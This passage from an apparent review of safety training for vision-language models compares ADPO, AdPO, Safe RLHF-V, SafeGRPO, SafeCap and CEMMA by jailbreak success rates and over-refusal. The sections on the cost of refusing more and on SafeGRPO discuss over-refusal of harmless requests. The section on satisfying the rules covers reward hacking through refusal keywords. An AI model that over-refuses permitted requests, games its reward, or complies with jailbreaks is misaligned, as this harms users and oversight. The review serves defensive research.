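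However, different values of $\beta$ complicate this comparison. On LLaVA-1.5, both methods with the new reference used $\beta = 0.01$, while DPO and AT-DPO used 0.1. In the earlier DPO example, the pair's weight fell to about 0.33 with $\beta = 0.1$, but it would still be about 0.48 with $\beta = 0.01$. The smaller value lets training move the model much further from its reference, which could explain some of the lower ASR and some of the damage to general ability.

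The preprint of *Adversary-Aware DPO* has a better comparison, because all four preference methods used $\beta = 0.1$ on LLaVA-1.6-7B.

| Training of LLaVA-1.6-7B | ASR, universal image | ASR, image per request | ASR, text jailbreaks | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 48.5% | 56.2% | 43.1 | 66.8 |
| SFT | 6.5% | 22.5% | 34.2% | 40.0 | 58.6 |
| DPO | 2.0% | 7.0% | 27.1% | 38.3 | 59.1 |
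| AR-DPO | 0.0% | 8.5% | 2.4% | 38.0 | 50.5 |
| AT-DPO | 0.5% | 3.5% | 21.3% | 38.9 | 58.2 |
| ADPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 37.6 | 50.9 |

Here the new reference model alone helped against text jailbreaks but not against the per-request attack. AR-DPO cut the ASR for text jailbreaks to 2.4%, while AT-DPO cut it only to 21.3%. Weng and colleagues suggest that AT-DPO generalises poorly to text because it alters only images. That doesn't explain why the reference model does so much better, since its training also alters only images. The ordinary examples in the reference model's loss, or its extra training on refusals, may explain the difference.

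Combining the two changes gave the best result on altered images, but text jailbreaks still worked on 8.4% of requests, a higher rate than with AR-DPO.

More importantly, neither version of the paper reports how well the reference model resists attacks before DPO begins. That model has already learned to refuse despite altered images, without any preference loss. If its ASR was near 1%, adversarial SFT rather than the preference pairs would account for nearly all of ADPO's protection on LLaVA-1.5.

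Direct adversarial training is the closest to such a control, but it uses a different loss. It minimises the harmful answer's log-probability minus the refusal's, both on the altered image, without a reference model. Weng and colleagues attribute its weaker protection to unstable training that degrades the model's writing. Its general scores don't support this, because LLaVA-1.5 scored 58.6 on LLaVA-Bench after direct adversarial training, compared with 59.5 originally and 48.2 after ADPO. The protection may be weaker because the training changed the model less.

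Weng and colleagues also tried altering the model's internal vectors at four depths instead of the pixels, hoping to defend against text attacks as well as image attacks. On LLaVA-1.6, text jailbreaks then had an ASR of 24.9%, much higher than with ADPO (8.4%) and barely lower than with ordinary DPO. They also replaced DPO with another preference loss, IPO. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding the adversarial training to IPO cut the per-request ASR from 9.5% to 0.5%, so the benefit of altered images doesn't depend on the exact form of the DPO loss.

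### The cost of refusing more

ADPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on MM-Vet from 29.9 to 24.2 and on LLaVA-Bench from 59.5 to 48.2, but its score on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, rose slightly from 32.7 to 33.7. MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench require written answers, which give the model more opportunity to refuse than a test where it mainly has to pick a letter. Weng and colleagues attribute the losses to the model becoming too cautious.

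They avoided most of this damage by replacing the single stock refusal in the chosen answers with refusals, written by GPT-4o, that explain the safety problem. LLaVA-1.5 then scored 29.2 on MM-Vet and 57.7 on LLaVA-Bench, close to its original level, and the per-request ASR stayed at 0.5%. Text jailbreaks worked somewhat more often, at 3.2%. On LLaVA-1.6, the explained refusals both raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 50.9 to 64.8 and cut the text ASR from 8.4% to 3.4%. Ding et al. similarly found that adding reasoning to the answers in VLGuard greatly reduced unnecessary refusals.

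The same pattern holds on newer models. The table gives the ASR of the per-request image attack.

| Model | No safety training | DPO | ADPO | ADPO with explained refusals | LLaVA-Bench: before, ADPO, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.0% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 88.0, 74.2, 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.5% | 7.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 97.1, 87.0, 93.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.5% | 33.5% | 9.0% | 7.0% | 73.3, 63.2, 72.2 |

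InternVL2 remains easier to attack than the other two models, but ADPO prevents most of the attacks that worked after ordinary DPO. For Qwen2-VL, ADPO stops attacks on only nine more of the 200 requests than ordinary DPO does, so ordinary DPO on this small training set may be enough for some purposes.

General tests like these show whether training has made everyday answers worse, but they contain few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The paper measures how often benign MM-Vet questions trigger a false alarm, and uses this rate and the ASR to choose $\alpha$. It does not test the models on an over-refusal benchmark such as MOSSBench. A model trained to give the same refusal to 200 varied requests could refuse many harmless questions about medicines or weapons without scoring much lower on MM-Vet.

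### How hard were the attacks?

The white-box tests use standard HarmBench requests, and the training set uses requests from HarmBench's multimodal and adversarial-training sets. These lists are separate, but requests written for one project are likely to resemble one another, and the paper reports no check for near-duplicates. The typographic and generated training images also use the same techniques as the fixed image tests. Forty of the training requests came with a blank image, and the name MMPGDBlank suggests that this attack starts from one too.

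Across three fixed tests, LLaVA-1.5 with ADPO had an average ASR of 0.07%, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o and 4.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is poor evidence that a small open model had become safer than the two hosted ones, because LLaVA had just been trained on formats similar to those in the tests, and the comparison doesn't include white-box attacks or unnecessary refusals. Newer models have since replaced both hosted models.

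Weng and colleagues never state whether they computed new images against each trained version of the model for their white-box tests. Their description of white-box attackers as exploiting the model's internal representation suggests that they did. If they reused the original images, the 0.5% reflects only a transfer attack. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* makes clear that its white-box attack computed images against the fine-tuned models.

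The paper also gives no value for the limit $\epsilon$ in training or testing. A small limit makes sense when an attacker wants a person to mistake the altered image for the original. But someone jailbreaking a chatbot usually uploads the image themselves, so they have no need to hide the changes. If ADPO trained against barely visible changes, a heavily altered image would fall outside the range the model was trained on.

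The researchers also did not report a stronger attack than those in the main table. The preprint lists its reliance on PGD as a limitation and proposes trying C&W, an older optimisation attack. The published paper adds training with FGSM, which finds a change to the image in a single gradient step and is generally weaker than PGD. AT-DPO still did better with FGSM than with PGD on LLaVA-1.5, cutting the per-request ASR to 4.0% rather than 8.5%. It did worse with FGSM on the other three models compared, most clearly on InternVL2, where the ASR was 26.0%, against 19.0% with PGD.

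A harder test would run the attack longer, start it from several images, and target harmful answers worded differently from the rejected ones in training. It would also combine an altered image with disguised text, since ADPO handles the two separately. Researchers could then gradually raise the limit on pixel changes. The ASR should rise with the limit, and if it stayed at zero even with unlimited changes, the attack would most likely be getting stuck.

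Even for the attack as run, one success in 200 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.4% at 95% confidence. Errors by the judge, HarmBench's classifier, matter less here than in most studies. The classifier can mistake harmless answers for harmful ones, which would inflate the high rates before training, but it is unlikely to miss many harmful answers after training, when nearly every answer is a stock refusal.

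Weng and colleagues found some evidence for the improvement in LLaVA-1.5's final hidden states. When they plotted these states in two dimensions, both white-box attacks moved harmful requests towards a group of harmless ones. The attacked requests stayed closer to the harmful group after ADPO, but not after SFT. The plot can't establish the cause, but it fits the view that these images work partly by preventing the layers that produce refusals from detecting a harmful request.

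### AdPO: training only the image encoder

*AdPO*, a method with nearly the same name by Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), instead uses preference optimisation to train the image encoder and leaves the language model unchanged. They want the encoder to produce useful features even from an altered image, so that the language model can answer as usual. Most of the safety training described so far leaves the encoder frozen and so does nothing to protect it.

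AdPO needs no harmful requests and no labels. It alters an image $v$ by searching for pixel changes that move the encoder's features as far as possible from the original ones, which gives an altered image $v'$. The model in training then describes both. Its description of the original becomes the chosen answer $y_w$, and its description of the altered image becomes the rejected answer $y_l$. Both halves of the pair are therefore bootstrapped. Using the log-ratio $\Delta$ from the DPO loss, the preference part is

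$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y_w \mid v,q) - \Delta(y_l \mid v',q)\big]\Big)$$

This rewards a good description of the original and discourages the mistaken description of the altered image. It never directly rewards a good description of the altered image, so Liu and colleagues add another loss that does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{alt}} = -\sum_t c_t \log p_t$$

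Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives the next token of $y_w$, given the altered image. The weight $c_t$ equals $p_t$, but training treats it as a constant when computing gradients. A token with probability 0.9 gets 18 times the weight of one with probability 0.05. Liu and colleagues use this weighting because they expect ordinary SFT to overfit. The final objective adds the two losses with equal weight.

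To save compute, ADPO trains the encoder inside a small VLM whose language model has 450 million parameters, then moves it into LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows the resulting model's performance on two tests of 500 images each, under an attack that aims to make its answers wrong. The attack limits are the most each pixel value can change on a scale of 255, and training used a limit of 2.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | VQAv2: original | VQAv2: limit 2 | VQAv2: limit 4 | COCO captions: original | COCO captions: limit 2 | COCO captions: limit 4 |
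|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| AdvSimplex, an earlier defence | 71.0 | 38.4 | 26.1 | 111.5 | 55.8 | 32.6 |
| AdPO | 73.6 | 52.3 | 37.6 | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 |

AdPO protects ordinary image understanding much better than the earlier method and barely lowers performance on unaltered pictures. The training loss on altered images seems to explain much of the improvement. The 2025 version of *AdPO* used plain SFT for that part and scored 34.1 on VQAv2 with a limit of 2, about the same as older methods. The final version switched to weighted tokens and scored 52.3, although other details may have changed as well.

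Liu and colleagues also ran a targeted attack, which tries to make LLaVA write a particular sentence, such as a false caption, fake news or incorrect medical advice. They ran it for up to 10,000 steps on 20 images for each of five sentences. It succeeded on all 100 attempts with the original encoder and on none with AdPO. Earlier defences allowed three to five successes, so the test is too small to rank AdPO above the best of them.

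None of these experiments tests jailbreaking. Forcing a model to write a fixed sentence is closer to a jailbreak than making it write a wrong caption, but the model has no reason to refuse a sentence about pizza on a table. The main results include no attack success rate on harmful requests. The 2025 version mentions additional experiments in which AdPO also improved jailbreak prevention, but its main results give no rate for them.

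If AdPO's protection carries over, it should only cover attacks that work by disturbing the encoder. AdPO doesn't change the language model's refusals, and in LLaVA-1.5 even a blank or unrelated picture weakened those. Typographic attacks should also still work, because LLaVA reads text in unaltered images almost as well with the AdPO encoder as before (35.5 on TextVQA, compared with 37.1). ADPO trains the refusals themselves, so the two methods could complement each other, but neither paper tests them together.

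Larger changes to the image also remain a problem for the encoder. When images were altered by twice the limit used in training, LLaVA with AdPO scored 37.6 on VQAv2, about half its score on unaltered images. An attacker who uploads the picture can alter it well beyond that limit.

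## Safe RLHF-V and SafeGRPO: separate rewards for safety

ADPO's stock refusals made LLaVA-1.5 harder to attack but also less useful. A preference pair can't record both effects because it records only which response is better. Two methods from 2025 score safety separately. Safe RLHF-V trains one network to score helpfulness and another to score harm. SafeGRPO uses fixed rules to score whether the model recognised a danger and responded appropriately.

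### How one label mixes two aims

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a neighbour's front door and asks how to open it without a key. One answer explains how in detail, another says only "I can't help with that", and a third declines, explains why and suggests asking the neighbour. An annotator judging helpfulness might rank the detailed answer first, but one judging safety would rank it last. With a single label, annotators have to decide whether helpfulness or safety matters more, and the training loss doesn't record their decision.

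SPA-VL prioritized harmlessness, but according to a safety classifier, most of its pairs didn't pair a safe answer with an unsafe one. "Chosen" therefore often meant that an answer was more helpful or less severely harmful. A model trained on these pairs has to learn from the same label that detail is good in some cases and bad in others.

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that training for helpfulness and training for safety can have very different effects on safety. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO in two separate runs, one on helpfulness labels and one on safety labels, then had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. GPT-4o preferred the trained model on safety in 23.5% of comparisons after the helpfulness run and 79.3% after the safety run.

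### BeaverTails-V: two labels for each pair

The labels come from BeaverTails-V, a dataset that Ji and colleagues built around 20 kinds of harm. They collected images with a web search engine and had a VLM write eight prompts for each, using both ordinary instructions and jailbreak strategies. Several VLMs then answered the roughly 32,000 prompts. To form each pair, the researchers picked one answer at random and matched it with the answer least similar to it. They also added short refusals from another model, at a rate of 4%, because most of the models rarely produced any.

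Each pair has one preference for helpfulness and another for safety. Unsafe answers also have a severity level, and a seven-point safety scale ranks a refusal that explains the danger above a bare refusal. Although the method's full name includes "human feedback", much of the labelling appears to come from GPT-4o. The paper justifies this by citing work in which GPT-4o matched human annotators.

The images seem to matter more in BeaverTails-V than in SPA-VL. On Qwen2-VL-7B, adding the image raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 3.6% to 27.6% for BeaverTails-V, compared with 4.0% to 10.8% for SPA-VL. The difference between the datasets was smaller on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the image added 21.6 points for BeaverTails-V and 18.8 for SPA-VL. But even a blank image weakens LLaVA-1.5's refusals, so its results are weak evidence about whether the harm comes from what the images show.

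### A reward, a cost and a multiplier

Safe RLHF-V adapts *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for text-only language models. It starts with two networks built from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The reward model $R$ learns from the helpfulness labels through the usual Bradley–Terry comparison. The cost model $C$ learns from the safety labels and gives more harmful answers higher scores.

The cost model needs something extra, because Bradley–Terry compares scores without fixing where zero lies, and a rule such as "keep the cost below zero" would mean nothing. Write $y_h$ for the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_s$ for the less harmful one. The cost model's loss is

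$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_s)\big) + k\log\sigma\big(l_h C(y_h)\big) + k\log\sigma\big(l_s C(y_s)\big)\Big]$$

The labels $l_h$ and $l_s$ equal 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and $k$ sets the weight of the last two terms. Those terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. The model can therefore learn which of two harmful answers is worse without marking the milder one as safe.

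Training then looks for the most helpful model whose average cost stays within a limit $b$:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le b$$

Here $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average reward and cost of the model's own answers. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns this constrained problem into one that PPO can handle:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,(J_C(\theta)-b)\big]$$

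The multiplier is the price of harm. After each round, training updates it by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_{[0,\,\nu_{\max}]}\big[\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\theta)-b)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the projection keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a maximum, $\nu_{\max}$. Take $b=0$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$. If the average cost is 2, the model has broken the limit, and $\lambda$ rises to 1.2. If the average cost is −2, $\lambda$ falls to 0.8. Training also divides the whole objective by $1+\lambda$, so at $\lambda=1$ reward and cost count equally, while at $\lambda=4$ cost has 80% of the weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this kind of update as standard in constrained preference training. (The appendix of *Safe RLHF-V* instead gives the earlier method's update, which changes $\log\lambda$.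 It moves in the same direction but never reaches exactly zero.)

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) criticises the text-only version as more complex and unstable than ordinary RLHF, because the model and the multiplier change together. Ji and colleagues found that simple multiplier updates could make a VLM collapse, so they added the maximum. In their training run, $\lambda$ rose quickly to this maximum while the model was still exceeding the limit, later oscillated, and then fell to zero as the cost settled.

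Safe RLHF-V also compares a fixed $\lambda$ with one that changes during training. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the results with a fixed $\lambda$ depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. When $\lambda$ could change, win rates for both safety and helpfulness ended near 70% from every starting value. This is a practical advantage because nobody knows the right value before training.

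Ji and colleagues state the constraint for every answer, but the multiplier responds only to a running average of the cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also writes the text-only constraint as an average. If 95% of answers have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which meets a limit of zero. Training could therefore fail to penalize a jailbreak that works on a few unusual prompts.

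The cost model also makes mistakes. With 30,000 preference pairs, it correctly classified answers as safe or unsafe 89.7% of the time and picked the safer answer in a pair 80.4% of the time. Safety was harder to learn than helpfulness, at least from these data. With 5,000 pairs, the cost model picked the safer answer only 54.5% of the time, close to guessing, while the reward model already reached 82.2% on helpfulness.

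### What the 34% gains measure

Ji and colleagues report that Safe RLHF-V improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. Both figures are based on win rates, with GPT-4o comparing the trained model's answers with the original model's, once for safety and once for helpfulness. An unchanged model would score 50%.

The paper doesn't explain how it calculated the two percentages, but they are probably relative gains over a 50% win rate. Averaged over five test sets, Safe RLHF-V's win rates on LLaVA-1.6-7B were 66.7% for safety and 67.1% for helpfulness. Relative to 50%, these are gains of 33.4% and 34.3%. The helpfulness gain matches the published figure, and the safety gain is close. So a "34% improvement in safety" probably means that GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer about two-thirds of the time. It doesn't mean 34% fewer harmful answers, because in any comparison both answers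 could be safe or both could be harmful.

The researchers compared Safe RLHF-V with DPO and PPO, each trained on only one kind of label, and with three existing preference methods. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO trained only on safety labels was safer than Safe RLHF-V on all five test sets.

| Test set | DPO on safety labels: safety win rate | Safe RLHF-V: safety win rate | Safe RLHF-V: helpfulness win rate |
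|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V | 79.3% | 57.9% | 77.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 76.6% | 72.0% | 77.4% |
| SPA-VL | 76.2% | 62.0% | 61.3% |
| VLGuard | 91.0% | 85.2% | 79.3% |
| VLSBench | 66.7% | 61.1% | 81.4% |

PPO on safety labels alone had even higher safety win rates on two of these sets, 95.7% on BeaverTails-V and 94.7% on SPA-VL. The argument for Safe RLHF-V is that it improves both helpfulness and safety. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, for example, its helpfulness win rate on MM-SafetyBench was 70.4%, while DPO on safety labels scored 43.1%, worse than no training. Training on safety labels alone wasn't always safer, either. On Qwen2-VL-7B, Safe RLHF-V had a safety win rate of 78.0% on VLGuard, compared with 59.6% for DPO on safety labels.

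The trained models were tested on some jailbreaks, in MM-SafetyBench and in the BeaverTails-V prompts based on jailbreak strategies. But the paper reports no ASR for these models, and no tests of them against gradient-altered images or adaptive attacks. Its ASR figures cover models without Safe RLHF-V training and a separate safety filter, Beaver-Guard-V, which checks answers and has the model rewrite them. The 40.9% safety improvement in the abstract comes from five rounds of that filter, not from preference training.

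Another weakness is that GPT-4o was used for both labelling and testing. If it gives higher ratings to answers with polite warnings, for example, training could teach the model to add them, and the test would count this as safety. Human ratings of a sample of answers would have helped check for this bias.

### SafeGRPO: each answer against its group

*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses rules instead of a learned reward or cost model. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that researchers use mainly for reasoning tasks with checkable answers. For each prompt, the model writes several answers (eight in these experiments), a rule scores each one, and training compares each score with the others in the group.

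If the scores are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\delta}$$

The tiny constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. GRPO makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In simplified form, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

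Take four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Ignoring $\delta$, the advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.5}{0.5}=1,\quad 1,\quad \frac{0-0.5}{0.5}=-1,\quad -1$$

If all four rewards are 1, or all four are 0, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that prompt, and only the drift penalty remains.

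When a jailbreak works every time, all the answers may earn the same low reward, and GRPO learns as little from that prompt as from one the model always handles well. It learns most where the model is inconsistent. If one answer in a group of eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the good answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38, so GRPO strongly reinforces a rare refusal. But the model must first produce that refusal itself, whereas SFT and DPO can supply one.

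### The rules

A fixed prompt tells the model to describe the image, then judge in turn whether the image, the text and their combination are safe, recording each judgement as a tag. If the model tags the combination as unsafe, it should refuse and briefly explain why. Otherwise, it should help.

The reward for the whole output is

$$R=F\times\big(0.5\,R_{\mathrm{tag}}+0.5\,R_{\mathrm{behaviour}}\big)$$

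$F$ is 1 if the output has all the required parts in order and 0 if it doesn't. The tag reward $R_{\mathrm{tag}}$ is zero unless the combined tag is right. A right combined tag earns 0.5, and the image and text tags add 0.25 each if they are right. The behaviour reward is 1 only if the combined tag is right and the model also does what that tag requires. For a correctly formatted response to an unsafe request, this gives:

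| Tags | Response | Tag reward | Behaviour reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Refuses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the combined tag right | Refuses | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| All right | Helps | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Combined tag wrong | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A refusal without a stated reason therefore earns no reward, and neither does labeling a harmless request unsafe. Rong and colleagues tested each half of the reward alone on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and both versions were less safe than the full method.

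### Which parts of the signal come from the model

Rong and colleagues call the method self-rewarded, which is only partly accurate because the model being trained does not determine which tags are right. It does generate the descriptions, reasoning, tags and final answers, and each answer's advantage depends on how it compares with the model's other answers in the same group.

The right tags come from SafeTag-VL-3K, a set of about 3,000 image-text pairs. Most come from VLGuard and SPA-VL, and the researchers turned 300 text prompts into typographic images. GPT-5 scored the safety of each pair's image, its text and the two combined from 0 to 10. The researchers labelled scores of 3 or lower "unsafe" and scores of 7 or higher "safe", and discarded pairs with any score in between or with low confidence. Volunteers checked a random sample, and the paper reports that their judgements agreed closely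 with the labels but gives no figure.

SafeGRPO bootstraps the answers and their relative ranking, but the underlying safety judgements come from GPT-5 and the scoring rules from the researchers. It saves the work of writing target answers and collecting preference pairs, though each training request must still be labelled safe or unsafe in advance.

### Jailbreaks, over-refusal and general ability

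Rong and colleagues compared SafeGRPO against SFT on VLGuard, SFT on the reasoning examples in Think-in-Safety, and ECSO, which needs no training and turns suspicious images into text. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The jailbreak column averages results on FigStep, VLGuard's test set and MM-SafetyBench. SIUO pairs images and texts that are each safe alone but unsafe together.

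| Method | Jailbreak safety score | SIUO safety score | Harmless requests refused (MOSSBench) | Average of five ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 86.5 | 21.0% | 78.0 |
| SFT on VLGuard | 97.0 | 90.5 | 95.0% | 16.9 |
| SFT on Think-in-Safety | 97.7 | 88.8 | 64.0% | 52.0 |
| ECSO | 95.7 | 89.3 | 26.3% | 78.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 99.0 | 94.3 | 20.0% | 78.8 |

SafeGRPO has the best score in every column, and results on the 4B model are similar. SafeGRPO is also the only training method here that didn't make the model refuse far more harmless requests. The safety scores are average ratings by GPT-4o-mini, rescaled to 100, so 99.0 doesn't mean that 1% of attacks succeeded. A score of 90 could come from harmful answers to a tenth of the requests or from small faults in all of them.

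The SFT baselines are weak. After training on VLGuard, the model scored 5.6% on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing should score far higher. Rong and colleagues explain that the model stopped writing answers in the format the tests require, so much of the drop reflects formatting more than lost knowledge. They also don't mention including ordinary examples in the SFT data, which had greatly reduced over-refusal in the original VLGuard experiments with LLaVA.

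The tests also resemble the training data, SafeTag-VL-3K, which contains typographic images and draws on VLGuard. This similarity favours SafeGRPO on all three jailbreak tests. SIUO is less similar, so the rise from 86.5 to 94.3 is more impressive than the near-perfect jailbreak score. It's also unclear whether the untrained model received the step-by-step safety prompt in these tests. If it didn't, the prompt could account for some of the difference, as the effect of the safety prompt on LLaVA-1.5 in VLSBench suggests.

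None of the attacks was adaptive, and the comparison includes no DPO model.

### A retest on another model

*SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a competing project, supplies some of the missing evidence. It also uses GRPO, but its model writes a caption before it answers, and another language model judges the result. Ma, Liu and colleagues retrained SafeGRPO on SafeGRPO's own data, starting from Qwen3.5-4B-Base. The average score on five safety tests (MM-SafetyBench, MSSBench, VLSBench, FigStep and MIS) rose from 38.3 to 45.0 out of 100 when the model answered directly. The average on six image-ability tests fell from 53.3 to 52.1.

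Ma and colleagues also trained the same starting model with SFT and DPO on SPA-VL. The next table gives results when every model had to write a caption first.

| Training | Data | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.4 |
| SFT | SPA-VL | 43.2 |
| DPO | SPA-VL | 41.4 |
| SafeCap | SPA-VL | 59.4 |
| SafeGRPO | SafeTag-VL-3K | 41.3 |
| SafeCap | SafeTag-VL-3K | 55.1 |

SafeGRPO and DPO each gained about one point. They used different data, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that group-relative rewards are inherently better. The comparison also favours SafeCap, which trains models to write captions before answers, the format used here. Without captions, SafeCap's lead over SafeGRPO on SafeTag-VL-3K was only 1.9 points. Qwen3.5-4B-Base has also had less post-training than the reasoning models for which Rong and colleagues designed their method. Even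 so, a score of 45 after training is far below 99, which suggests that SafeGRPO's original results depended a good deal on the model and the tests.

Ma and colleagues combine helpfulness and safety by multiplication. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 5 for usefulness ($u$) and risk ($h$), and the reward is $u\times 0.35^h$. An answer with a usefulness of 5 and no risk gets a reward of 5. With a risk of 2, it would get about 0.6, less than the 1 that a safe but barely useful refusal might get. Multiplication makes it hard for helpfulness to offset risk. The researchers chose it partly because subtracting risk from usefulness can produce negative rewards, which make an empty refusal look comparatively good.

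The largest average gain, SafeCap's improvement on SPA-VL data, can mislead because about half of it comes from one test, FigStep, where the score rose from 35.8 to 84.0. On MSSBench, the only one of the five tests that also rewards helping in safe scenes, accuracy fell from 52.9% to 49.3%, about what a model would get by treating every scene the same way.

### Satisfying the rules without becoming safer

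The crudest shortcut is to refuse everything. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training Qwen3-VL models with a reward that checked the output's structure and strongly favoured refusal. A much larger VLM then judged whether each answer had exploited the reward instead of doing the task. On clear-cut requests, it counted 42.6% of the 2B model's answers and 18.3% of the 32B model's as exploitation. However, 54.9% of the 32B model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning.

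When Yao and colleagues added keyword matching against reference answers to the reward, the rate fell to 25.5% for the 2B model and 11.9% for the 32B model. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised the 2B model's rate slightly, to 27.7%, because the model could mention the right objects without using the picture. Exploitation was worse on ambiguous requests under all three rewards. GRPO was the most consistently resistant of three algorithms, but about half of the GRPO models' answers still counted as exploitation when one exact refusal phrase earned a large reward.

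A model trained with SafeGRPO cannot earn full reward by refusing everything, because it loses the behaviour reward when it refuses a harmless request. The MOSSBench results support this, as the model refused 20% of harmless requests after training and 21% before. That is a difference of only three requests if the test has 300, as the percentages suggest. Discarding borderline training cases also avoids the ambiguity that Yao and colleagues found harmful, but it leaves the model without practice on such cases.

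The model could still exploit subtler shortcuts, because the rule detects refusals by searching for words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unsafe". Phrase matching makes known errors, and these carry over into the reward. A response that apologizes and then gives the harmful help could earn the full reward, while a helpful answer could be penalized for containing the word "cannot".

SafeGRPO's rules also leave the reasoning unchecked and look only at the tags, although Rong and colleagues introduced the method partly because a model's reasoning can itself contain unsafe material. A model could work through the dangerous details, tag the request correctly, refuse, and still get a reward of 1. It could also get some tags right from the wording alone, because VLGuard's safe and unsafe questions tend to begin with different words.

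Comparing answers within a group can also reinforce harmful ones. Suppose none of the four answers to an unsafe request is a refusal. Two tag the danger correctly but help anyway, scoring 0.5 each, and two tag it wrongly and score 0. The advantages are again 1, 1, −1, −1, so training makes the first two, which are harmful, more likely. This may still be a useful step if recognising danger later leads to refusal.

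Nobody has shown that SafeGRPO's models do these things. The format check, the requirement for a correct combined tag and the penalty for drifting from the reference model all make it harder. The final tests do too, because GPT-4o-mini rated whole responses and probably would not have given a bare "sorry" a good rating. Checking the reasoning text, and how often the refusal rule agrees with human readers, would be more informative than another benchmark score.

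Safety scores can also overstate how safe a model is before training. Ma and colleagues noticed that Qwen3.5-2B-Base scored surprisingly well on FigStep, at 50.2, when it had to write a caption first. It often just described the empty numbered list in the picture, and the judge counted that as safe. After SafeCap training, the score fell to 39.6. Of the 81 answers that changed from safe to harmful, 66 had originally described only the blank list, so in most of these cases the untrained model had failed to carry out the attack's request.

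## CEMMA, SPO-VLM and MMAligner: changing attacks and other defences

SafeGRPO and SPA-VL train a model on requests collected before training. ADPO recomputes its images during training but doesn't change the wording of its requests. CEMMA keeps the images fixed while another model rewrites the text, then trains the defended model on the attacks that succeed. SPO-VLM and MMAligner instead change the internal vectors from which the model produces an answer or a refusal. Of CEMMA, SPO-VLM and MMAligner, only SPO-VLM uses preference optimisation, so the other two mainly show how much protection is possible without it.

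### CEMMA: training on the attacks that succeed

*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CEMMA, a loop between an attacker and a defender. Each round starts with a small population of jailbreak prompts, initially taken from existing benchmarks. The defender answers them, and a judge scores how harmful each answer is and whether it addresses the intended request. Successful prompts go into an archive. A language model then writes the next population by rewording successful prompts, giving failed ones the framing of successful ones, or revising another prompt using what distinguishes a success from a failure. The researchers fine-tune the defender on the archive and a much larger set of harmless conversations, and the next round attacks the updated model.

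Shi and colleagues take the defender's own harmful answers, rewrite each one as a refusal, and use the refusals as targets for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each harmful answer and its refusal could form a preference pair, but CEMMA doesn't train on the harmful answer. Its results are therefore evidence about updating the training requests, not about preference losses.

Shi and colleagues first tested the attacker alone, evolving 60 prompts over five generations against a fixed model, Qwen-VL-Plus. The starting prompts had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 39% on both SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench. When GPT-5 wrote the new prompts, the best generation reached 79% on both. Some of this rise may be an artefact, because a reworded prompt keeps the request of its successful parent. Later generations can therefore contain more of the requests that Qwen-VL-Plus already answered.

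CEMMA's full loop used three rounds of 20 prompts, with Qwen3-Max as the attacker. If the loop ran as described, the archive held at most 60 prompts. The table compares CEMMA with SFT on the original, fixed set of attacks. MML is an attack with several variants, and the training data included Mirror but not WR.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B: before | Fixed set | CEMMA | LLaVA-1.5-7B: before | Fixed set | CEMMA |
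|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen: MML-Mirror | 90.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
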